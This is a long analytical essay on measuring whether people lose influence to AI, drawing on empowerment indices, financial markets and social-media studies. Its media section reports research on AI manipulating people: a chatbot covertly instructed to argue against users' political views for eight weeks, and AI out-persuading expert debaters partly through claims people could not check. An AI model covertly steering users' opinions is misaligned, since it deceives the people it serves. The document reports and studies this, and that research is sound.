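Economists who study poverty have tried to measure empowerment for decades, mostly to find out whether aid projects give women and poor people more say over their lives. In *Measuring Empowerment in Practice* (2005), Ruth Alsop and Nina Heinsohn of the World Bank divided the problem into three questions: whether a person has the opportunity to choose, whether they use it, and whether they get the result they wanted. To measure women's political power, for example, a researcher would ask whether the country holds elections, whether women try to vote, and whether they succeed.

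The same questions apply to decisions made by AI. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses loans to 1,000 applicants. Of these, 900 have a right to ask for a human review, 90 ask for one, and 9 get the decision changed. The bank can truthfully say that 90% of them can appeal, while a critic can say that fewer than 1% succeeded. The drop from 900 to 90 is the hardest to interpret, because the other 810 may have accepted the refusal as fair, never heard of the right, or thought a review was pointless.

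Solava Ibrahim and Sabina Alkire proposed questions that help with such cases in *Agency and Empowerment* (2007). Their survey asks who normally makes various household decisions. It then asks people who don't make a decision themselves whether they could if they wanted to. A woman who leaves the bills to her husband because they bore her gives a different answer from one whose husband won't let her see them. The survey also asks whether people act as they do because somebody makes them, to avoid blame, or because they think it right. Similar questions would help a study of chatbot users tell convenience from dependence and learn something about users' values that transcripts don't show.

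The best-known attempt to turn such answers into a single number is *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (2013), by Alkire, Ruth Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, which the American government's aid agency helped to launch in 2012. It covers five areas: decisions about farming, ownership of assets and access to credit, control of income, leadership in the community, and use of time. A woman counts as empowered if she does well enough on indicators that make up at least 80% of the total weight. The main part of the index is

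$$E = H + (1-H)\,A$$

where $H$ is the share of women who are empowered and $A$ is the average share of the weighted indicators on which the remaining women do well enough. If 40% of women are empowered and the others do well enough on 55% of the indicators, $E$ is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.73. This makes up 90% of the final score, and a comparison with men in the same households supplies the rest.

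Researchers can break the index down to see whether, for example, a lack of credit or free time is holding women back. But the weights are a matter of judgement and can produce odd results. Control of income has a weight of 20%, so a woman with no say over household income can still count as empowered if she does well enough on everything else.

In practice, interviews took a long time, and many people struggled to understand the abstract questions about why they acted as they did. A shorter version in 2015 dropped those questions and three of the other indicators. It was cheaper to use, but it no longer measured whether women were acting on their own values, which is the part closest to situational disempowerment.

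Couples also disagree about who decides. *He Says, She Says* (2021), by Kate Ambler and colleagues, compared the answers of husbands and wives in Bangladesh. Wives more often reported that the couple decided together or owned something together, and husbands more often said that the husband did so alone. A company's managers and its AI engineers might disagree in the same way about who sets its prices, so researchers should ask both.

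In *Resources, Agency, Achievements* (1999), Naila Kabeer warned that counting decisions can overstate people's power, because surveys often ask about minor matters that custom already leaves to women, such as what to cook. Choices about marriage, work or children affect a life far more.

Formal rights can also be a misleading measure of power. Microcredit programmes in Bangladesh lent mainly to women and cited those loans as a sign of empowerment. Anne Marie Goetz and Rina Sen Gupta found in *Who Takes the Credit?* (1996) that women had kept full or significant control of only about 37% of the loans, and that male relatives controlled many of the others. Similarly, a minister who signs whatever an AI system drafts could have formal authority over decisions but little control of them.

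A promising way to choose better questions is to test them against long interviews. Seema Jayachandran, Monica Biradavolu and Jan Cooper interviewed 209 married women in the Indian state of Haryana at length and scored how much control each had over her life. They then looked for the short survey questions that best predicted those scores. Five questions predicted the scores as well as the whole list did. Researchers could apply this method to AI by interviewing a few hundred chatbot users and checking which ratings of their transcripts match what they report. That would be a much better test than one person's labels on 50 conversations, though interviews can't detect an influence that users never noticed.

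### Indicators for whole societies

Measuring a whole society's control over its future is harder, partly because it is unclear what to compare the results with. An investigator can check whether a company meets the goals its directors set, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no such authority and no explicit goals. It defines control at that level as the collective capacity to set and change the goals that determine humanity's future. This definition is sensible, but it includes little that can be counted.

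Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Few of them have good data:

| Proposed indicator | Data so far | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Long official records | It has many causes besides AI |
| AI's share of national income | No official figures | AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of people and other machines |
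| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and AI spending without supervision | Almost none | Companies don't record or publish it |
| Share of popular culture made by people | Partial, for example from music streaming | The maker may not be the one who decides what becomes popular |
| Number and depth of relationships with AI | Occasional surveys | Such relationships may add to human ones or replace them |
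| Complexity of laws | Public texts | Laws grew more complex before AI |
| Whether democratic methods still affect policy | Academic studies and expert ratings | Results come slowly and experts dispute them |

AI's share of national income depends heavily on how it is defined. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract. An AI system drafts it for $1, and a lawyer spends an hour checking it instead of ten hours doing the whole job. The AI's cost is 0.1% of the contract's price, but it saved 90% of the lawyer's time, and neither figure shows who decided what the contract says.

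Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of laws as a sign of whether people can still understand their own laws. Complexity is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues found in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020) that federal law in the United States and Germany had grown much larger and more complex over about 25 years, before AI could have written any of it. AI may also now help ordinary people to understand such laws, so their influence could grow even as the laws become more complex.

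*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) instead looks at who holds power over whom, starting with four groups: technology companies, governments, universities and the public. For each pair, it would record the details that Dahl asked for about one group's power over the other, as well as what each side gives up when that power is used. For example, a technology company's power over a university might come from its money and computers. The company might use that power by funding research, and so change what scientists study.

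The index has no data yet. Kim and colleagues recommend that experts from all four groups choose the indicators through several rounds of anonymous surveys. They warn against reducing power to money or one number, and admit that some indicators would be crude. For example, counting an organisation's press releases would reveal little about whether it decides what the news covers.

The index's larger limitation is that it defines power as a relation among human actors. It could show that technology companies were gaining power over everyone else, but not that people in all four groups were losing influence to AI systems. It would measure the concentration of power, which is only one possible form of disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has the opposite limitation. It uses a scale of agency from 0 to 1 for humanity as a whole, so the same value could describe a society where everyone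 has some influence or one where a few people have nearly all of it.

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, aims to bring indicators for the economy, culture and society together with recent news on gradual disempowerment. That could make trends easier to follow, but gathering statistics doesn't fill the gaps in the table. The influence of AI, which is the site's subject, also differs from human disempowerment, because people can lose influence to a monopoly that uses no AI, or keep it in an economy full of AI that obeys their laws.

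### AI's share of the work and people's sense of control

Many of these indicators measure how much work AI does, but its share of the work can differ greatly from its share of influence. Suppose 200 people apply for a job. An AI system sorts the applications in a minute and passes five to a manager, who interviews those applicants for ten hours and hires one. Measured by time, the manager did nearly all the work. But the AI system made 195 of the 199 rejections, and the manager never saw those applicants. By contrast, an AI system that transcribes a novelist's dictation produces all of the text but has almost no influence on what it says.

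As *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues, someone who has the final say over whether to use something an AI system made doesn't necessarily control what it does. The manager could reject all five candidates and still have no way to reach a good applicant among the other 195.

Asking people whether they feel in control doesn't solve the problem. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people forecast students' test scores and offered them a statistical model's help. When participants couldn't change the model's forecasts, fewer than half chose to use it. When they could, around 70% chose to use it, and it hardly mattered whether they could adjust each forecast by ten points or only two. A company could therefore make its users feel in charge by letting them make a small adjustment that rarely affects the outcome.

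People can also underestimate how much control they have. A town's residents may feel powerless because they have never heard of a procedure that would let them block a project. Surveys of felt control are useful because people who feel powerless may stop trying, but researchers need to compare the answers with what happens when people act.

### What a usable measure must do

Suppose a city has 40 neighbourhood boards that choose which streets to repair, and it plans to give them an AI system that ranks the options. A study of whether residents lose influence would have to do the following:

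1. **Say whose influence it measures, over what, and compared with when.** "Residents' influence over street repairs, compared with the year before the AI system" is something a researcher can check. "Human agency in the city" is not.
2. **Provide a comparison without AI.** The city could give the system to 20 boards chosen by lot and let the other 20 wait two years. Otherwise a budget cut in the same year could look like an effect of AI.
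3. **Record having a choice, using it and getting the result separately.** The study would count how many residents can object to a plan, how many do, and how often the plan changes.
4. **Include the options that never reached the boards, and give important decisions more weight.** Closing a bridge for a year matters more than repainting a crossing. The city would also have to keep a list of the repairs that the system left out.
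5. **Test influence by changing something.** The system could put equally urgent repairs in random order. If boards nearly always approve whatever comes first, the ranking is making the decision, even if every member feels in control.
6. **Follow the same people for long enough.** After two years, the city could switch the system off for a month and see whether the boards still plan as well as they did before.
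7. **Let outsiders check the results.** Independent researchers would need the records, long interviews with some residents, and enough test cases to estimate how often any AI rater makes mistakes, especially about rare events.
8. **State in advance what would count as no loss.** If residents' objections succeed as often as before and the boards can still manage without the system, the study should report that they kept their influence, however much of the paperwork AI now does.
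9. **Report the parts separately.** Residents might gain a clearer view of the budget and lose the ability to get a street onto the list. Dahl's doubts about adding up different kinds of power apply here, because any total would depend on how many cracked pavements the researcher thinks a clear budget is worth.

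## Finance: decisions already made by intermediaries and algorithms

Financial firms keep unusually good records of who decided what. Exchanges time-stamp every order, American fund managers publish their shareholder votes, and lenders in many countries must give reasons when they refuse a loan. Many of these records predate current AI, so finance is a fair place to test the view that AI continues an older loss of human control.

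Individuals never had much control over finance, so the baseline for comparison is modest. In 1950 an American with some savings could choose which shares to buy, vote them at company meetings and argue with a bank manager about a loan. But company directors usually got the votes they wanted, and the bank manager could refuse the loan without saying why.

### Trading faster than people can react

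In algorithmic trading, a computer program chooses the timing, size or price of orders. *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets* (Lim, Singh and Stobo, 2025), a technical note for the International Monetary Fund, estimates that algorithmic trading makes up at least 30% of share trading in the United States, Europe, Asia and Latin America. In high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, firms buy and sell within thousandths of a second or less. It already made up about 55% of American and 40% of European share trading a decade ago, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016).

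The programs decide less than these figures suggest. When a pension fund manager sells a million shares, a program may split the sale into thousands of small orders, but the manager has made the main decision. Still, how a program carries out an instruction can matter a great deal. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour.

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the share prices of 500 large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and there were fewer buyers than usual.

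| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency firms that had bought some of the contracts start selling too, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than before; the price falls another 1.7% |
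| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers stop E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| Until about 3:00 | Many firms have paused their programs, and some shares trade at one cent or at $100,000 |
| After the market closes | The exchanges agree to cancel the most extreme trades |

The fund company had set its program to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. This created a feedback loop. If high-frequency firms pass the same 1,000 contracts around ten times, volume is 10,000 and the program sells another 900, even though there are no new buyers. The first 75,000 contracts sold in about 20 minutes, compared with more than five hours in a similar earlier sale, when the company used people as well as several programs that took account of price.

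*The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, concluded that high-frequency firms did not cause the crash, because they traded that day much as they had on the previous three days. It found that longer-term buyers eventually stepped in and pushed prices back up. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, explained that the five-second pause helped by giving people and firms time to enter, change or cancel orders.

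A computer halted trading at 2:45:28 by applying a rule that people had written in advance, and no person made the decision at the time. Another such rule, which would have halted the whole stock market, did not take effect, because so late in the day it required a fall of 20% and the market had fallen by less than 10%.

People did decide which trades to cancel. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*, the exchanges voided 20,761 trades in 326 securities, but only where the price was at least 60% away from its earlier level. Someone who sold a $40 share for $17 therefore had to accept the loss, though a sale at $15 would have been cancelled. The SEC later acknowledged that the way the exchanges chose this threshold had added to investors' confusion.

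The SEC then banned the placeholder quotes behind the one-cent and $100,000 trades and introduced price bands for individual shares, according to SIFMA (2020), a trade association for securities firms. Exchange officials and regulators can still override the trading algorithms, but ordinary investors can only ask them to. Even with detailed records, regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation of about half an hour of trading.

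Ordinary investors have still gained from automation. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) found that algorithmic trading made large companies' shares cheaper to trade. But the fastest firms take some of the benefit. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) studied races to trade on out-of-date prices in London. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses. The researchers estimated that such races cost other investors about $5 billion a year worldwide.

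So far, AI in trading has mostly replaced or extended older algorithms. In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF reported that most firms it consulted wanted a "human in the loop" and would not use a strategy people could not understand. Funds that let AI choose their investments held less than $1 billion in total. A human in the loop can approve a strategy and switch it off, but can't check each trade when trades take millionths of a second.

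The caution of 2024 may not last. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that endangered the whole system, but that the risks could grow rapidly. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) also describes simulations to find out when AI trading agents might all sell at once. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, is working on sound practices for financial firms that use AI.

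### Who votes the shares

American households directly owned about nine-tenths of the country's shares in the early 1950s and directly own well under half today. Many people now invest through index funds, which hold shares in every company on a list. The fund legally owns the shares, so its manager votes on matters such as directors and executive pay. In 2025 BlackRock, the largest fund manager, voted on 154,000 proposals at 16,500 meetings, or about 600 every working day, which is more than any saver could study.

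In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies. They expected the share to reach about 40% within two decades. It is probably above 25% now because index funds have grown, though managers have also begun to hand some votes back to their investors. The three don't always vote alike, but even with 25% of the votes, if they all oppose a proposal, it needs more than two-thirds of the remaining votes to pass. Many of the possible winning majorities therefore include them.

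Savers get a cheap, diversified investment in return, but their manager has little reason to vote carefully. If a manager charges 0.04% a year and better oversight adds $1 million to the value of a fund's shares, the manager earns an extra $400 a year.

Many fund managers therefore buy advice from proxy advisers, companies that recommend how to vote. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis dominate this business. Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen measured the influence of ISS in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016). At the time, ISS looked more closely at companies whose share returns fell below a cut-off. Malenko and Shen compared companies just above and just below it, which were otherwise much alike, and found that a negative recommendation reduced support for executives' pay by about 25 percentage points. Dahl's measure of power is based on the same sort of comparison.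 Before AI had any part in it, savers' votes had already passed to fund managers, and often in practice to advisers the savers had never heard of.

### What savers did when they could choose

Since 2023, Vanguard has let some savers choose among several voting policies for their share of a fund, though they can't vote on individual proposals. One policy follows Vanguard's own judgement, another follows each company's board, and a third gives weight to environmental and social concerns.

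Vanguard (2025) reported that about 82,000 of some 4 million eligible savers had picked a policy by July 2025, or about 2% of the people, with 3.4% of the eligible money. In an earlier survey, 57% of investors had said they were interested in such schemes. By February 2026, the scheme covered 22 million people, according to Vanguard (2026). Many more savers now have a choice, but the coverage figure doesn't show whether they use it.

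Apathy is only part of the explanation. Participation was 9% of eligible assets among savers who held their funds directly with Vanguard and could choose a policy in their own accounts. Some of the other savers may never have heard of the scheme. Ignoring it can also be sensible, since one person's holding almost never changes the result of a vote. Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick found in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (2022) that even small shareholders who own shares directly cast votes for only about a third of their shares.

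Among savers who chose a voting policy, those holding 65% of the money picked something other than Vanguard's own. Savers who agree with Vanguard have little reason to choose, so this doesn't show that most savers disagree with it. But it does show that a single manager's vote can hide real differences among savers. Among participating savers with direct accounts, those under 45 chose the environmental and social policy for 42% of their money, compared with 17% for older savers.

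Large clients are more active. In June 2026, BlackRock clients with $923 billion in index funds, about 23% of the eligible money, were using a similar scheme. Many of BlackRock's clients are institutions such as pension funds, which have staff to make the choice. Much of the influence returned to clients therefore goes to other intermediaries, and a saver who picks an adviser's policy is also only switching from one intermediary to another.

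### JPMorgan's AI adviser

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business said in an internal memo that it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at American companies. It is replacing them with an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ. According to the memo, JPMorgan was the first major investment firm to make this change. Reuters (2026), in *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, and ESG Today, in *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, both reported having seen the memo.

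The lawyers Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) write in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that JPMorgan's AI system, Proxy IQ, analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to the portfolio managers who run the funds. The managers can presumably still reject its advice. This is a more limited role than in some accounts, which say that Proxy IQ manages the whole voting process. Proxy IQ therefore replaces outside analysts and their standard policies, and savers have the same formal say as before.

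The change could even spread influence more widely. When hundreds of managers follow the same two advisers, an adviser's mistake affects them all. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that Glass Lewis had also decided to stop issuing its standard recommendations, so more managers will have to form their own views. But if many of them build their systems on the same AI model, they could still all make the same mistakes.

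An in-house system is also harder for outsiders to question. A company that thinks ISS has misread its accounts can say so publicly, and ISS clients may listen, but Proxy IQ's recommendations are private. American funds must still publish their votes, but those records don't show how often JPMorgan's portfolio managers reject the system's advice.

### Refusing a loan by formula

Fair, Isaac and Company sold its first credit-scoring system in 1958, and its FICO score became widely available to American lenders in 1989. The score estimates how likely someone is to repay, based on information such as late payments and existing debts. In consumer lending, AI therefore often replaces an older formula. It is more likely to replace a person's judgement where loan officers still decide, as with some small-business loans.

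Replacing a human decision-maker with an algorithm could benefit the applicant. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, American lenders could ask a married woman for her husband's signature or refuse her outright. Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Gail Perry and Peter Zorn found in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002) that a statistical system predicted defaults better than human underwriters and approved more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had served badly. Their data came from Freddie Mac, the mortgage company that built the system and had an interest in the result.

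More advanced methods may spread the gains less evenly among borrowers. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and colleagues used American mortgage records to compare how well a traditional formula and machine learning predicted defaults. Machine learning was somewhat more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch.

American lenders must give a refused applicant the main reasons, but the applicant has no general right to have a person review the decision. Under European data protection law, an applicant can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result when a lender makes a significant decision by automated means alone. For years it was unclear whether this covered credit scores, because the scoring agency could say that the lender had made the decision, even if the lender simply followed the score. In 2023 the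 EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German agency SCHUFA that producing the score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

In a second case, decided in 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

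Lenders generally don't have to publish how many people ask for a human review or how many succeed, so nobody knows how well this right works. The evidence is better for a related American right, to dispute errors in the records behind a score. In a 2012 study, the Federal Trade Commission had researchers help 1,001 people check their credit reports. Of these, 262 disputed possible errors that mattered, and 206 got at least one change. About one in 20 of all participants moved into a better risk category.

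Far fewer people use this right without help. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the large credit agencies received about 8 million disputes in 2011, when they had files on more than 200 million people. If the other study's sample was typical, over 50 million people could have found something to dispute. The low number of disputes is therefore poor evidence that people were satisfied.

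These rights also don't give applicants influence over the rules. An applicant can prove that a missed payment never happened, but can't make the lender give less weight to missed payments. The lender's managers can change the formula, and regulators and courts can overrule the lender.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were using AI. The Stack reported from the same survey that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures are two years old, come from the firms themselves, and don't show how often staff change an automated result. If a loan officer approves 500 automated refusals a day, the firm can truthfully say that a human makes the final decision, even though the officer has less than a minute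 for each.

### Less individual say, but not yet less human say

Compared with 1950, individuals have less influence over the companies their savings are invested in, and borrowers are less likely to deal with somebody who can make an exception. In return, many people have gained cheaper investments and easier credit. Most of the lost influence went to other people, such as fund managers, advisers, lenders and the officials who write market rules. This supports the continuation view for individuals. It gives little support to the claim that humanity as a whole has lost control of finance, since people could still cancel trades made on 6 May 2010 and change the rules afterwards.

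The flash crash differed from older cases because, for some seconds, events moved too fast for anyone to intervene. People kept control only through rules they had written earlier, and one of those rules, the market-wide halt, did not help that day. Such rules work as long as their designers can foresee how the system might fail. Failures could be much harder to foresee with AI agents that adapt to one another than with a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume.

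Savers also have what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit influence, because fund managers need their money. An unhappy saver can usually move to another fund easily, though they may have to pay tax. If wages collapsed and most new savings came from the owners of AI companies, fund managers would have much less reason to care what ordinary households wanted, even if every household could still choose a voting policy.

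## Media: who selects what people see and believe

Newspaper readers have never been able to look up the stories an editor rejected, whereas American savers can look up how their fund managers voted. In 1949 the researcher David Manning White asked an editor at a small American newspaper to spend a week keeping every news agency story he rejected and noting his reasons. White reported in *The "Gate Keeper"* (1950) that the editor had rejected about nine-tenths of what arrived. He rejected many stories for lack of space, but some because he considered them propaganda or disliked stories about suicide.

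### Owners, advertisers and readers

In the 1970s three companies, ABC, CBS and NBC, had about 90% of America's evening television audience. Who owns a news outlet matters because its politics can affect votes. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns where cable companies had added the conservative channel Fox News by 2000 with similar towns where they had not. They estimated in *The Fox News Effect* (2007) that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

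Advertisers had some influence too. Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz found in *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006) that American personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend the funds of companies that advertised in them. They found no such pattern in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*.

Owners and advertisers still needed an audience. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that the political slant of American newspapers depended much more on the politics of local readers than on who owned the paper. Readers as a group therefore had implicit influence over the news, although a single reader had hardly any.

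### How a feed ranks posts

Social networks have handed much of the editor's job to recommender systems, software that chooses what to show each person and in what order. Twitter, since renamed X, made its ranking code public in March 2023, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) recounts. The software predicted how likely a user was to react to each post in various ways, then added up the predictions:

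$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of a reaction and $w_i$ is its weight. In spring 2023, the weights included 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −74 for a negative reaction such as muting the author.

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.235. A political insult has a 4% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.5% chance of a negative reaction. It scores 0.02 + 0.675 − 0.37 = 0.325, so it appears above the photo.

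This kind of ranking serves the platform, which sells more advertising when people stay longer. It serves users only to the extent that they react to what they want to see. Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about particular posts for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked to those in a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The algorithm's picks also contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents.

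A platform's owners can change its ranking without asking anyone. Facebook made news less visible this way, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested whether the platforms' feeds were changing people's politics. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports what happened when some users got a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so the algorithm had been filtering out some of both. Three months later, their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility to the other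 party had not changed significantly.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For some users, the team reduced the share of posts they saw from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36%. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, and the researchers could rule out all but small effects. Meta had no power to block publication.

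These results are evidence against the idea that a feed quickly remakes its users' opinions, but weaker evidence about what years of social media do to a country. The participants' friends still had their usual feeds, and the participants had used the platforms for years before the experiment. Facebook had also adopted emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so even the unaltered feed probably contained less misinformation than usual.

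### Why an experiment on X found political effects

The Meta experiments changed feeds that an algorithm had already shaped. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when the algorithm is new to people. They assigned 4,965 American users at random to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The changes, in percentage points, were:

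| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Dislikes Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. The algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11% and showed more posts from political activists. People who switched it on began following more conservative activists, and they would have kept seeing those activists' posts even after returning to the chronological feed.

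This may help explain why the Meta experiment with chronological feeds found no effect on attitudes. If an algorithm led someone to follow an activist in 2018, turning it off in 2020 would not have made that person unfollow the activist. The explanation is plausible but unproven. People who had chosen X's chronological feed may react differently from others, and Facebook has much less politics on it than X. The estimates are also imprecise. The true effect on policy priorities, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

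Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar tilt on X before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership may not explain the rightward shift. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit with automated accounts, found that the algorithm boosted right-leaning posts for accounts of every political leaning, so it isn't just giving conservatives what they like. The audit can't show whether anyone intended the tilt.

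Neither switch in Gauthier's experiment changed how people felt about the other party, but another experiment on X did. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 users install a browser extension. An AI model identified posts expressing attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

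On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Feelings nationally had taken about three years to change that much. The two experiments on X are compatible because they changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of the hostile posts, whereas people in Gauthier's experiment saw a different mixture of news, entertainment and activism.

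### Persuasion by conversation

A feed can only choose among posts that somebody has written. A chatbot can write a new argument for each person and answer objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The effects, in points, were:

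| Human persuaders | Average effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

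AI won mainly by providing more information. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

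When participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. But among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months after the policy discussions, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who are using it for something else. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it, starting with four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second group used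 a neutral chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though a fuller measure of opinion showed a small effect.

Much of the difference arose because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it. When the chatbot did bring up basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

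Comparing 21 with 1 somewhat exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured the open effect right after the conversation, whereas many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the day before that survey, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group. It was still less than a third of the open effect, so timing explains only part of the gap.

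Covert persuasion also made the product less attractive to users, who rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make the chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, and more users would probably notice.

This is good evidence that a hidden instruction won't easily let a chatbot control people's opinions. But even a 1-point shift could have mattered in Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin in 2020, when the candidates were less than one percentage point apart in each state. The chatbot in the experiment also had no control over what else people read. X and the chatbot Grok have the same owner, who could in principle use X's feed to raise a subject and Grok to argue about it. Neither study tested that combination.

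### Many songs, few listeners

AI could produce most of a culture's new works without taking over that culture, as music streaming shows. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer (2025) received over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 34% of all new music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), written for Deezer, reports that the number had reached nearly 90,000 by October 2026 and that these tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days. Yet AI tracks accounted for only 1–3% of listening.

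Even that overstates the audience for AI tracks, because up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated by programs that play a song repeatedly to collect royalties. If AI tracks received 2% of all streams and 85% of those were fake, real plays of AI music would make up 0.3% of the total.

AI music's low share of streams doesn't show that listeners have rejected it. Streams include plays of songs from every decade, and most new songs by people also get very few. A fairer test would compare AI and human tracks uploaded in the same week. Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and playlists, which lowers their share of streams. In a survey for the company, 97% of people couldn't tell AI music from human music in a short blind test. A service that wanted cheaper music could recommend AI tracks instead, and many listeners might not notice.

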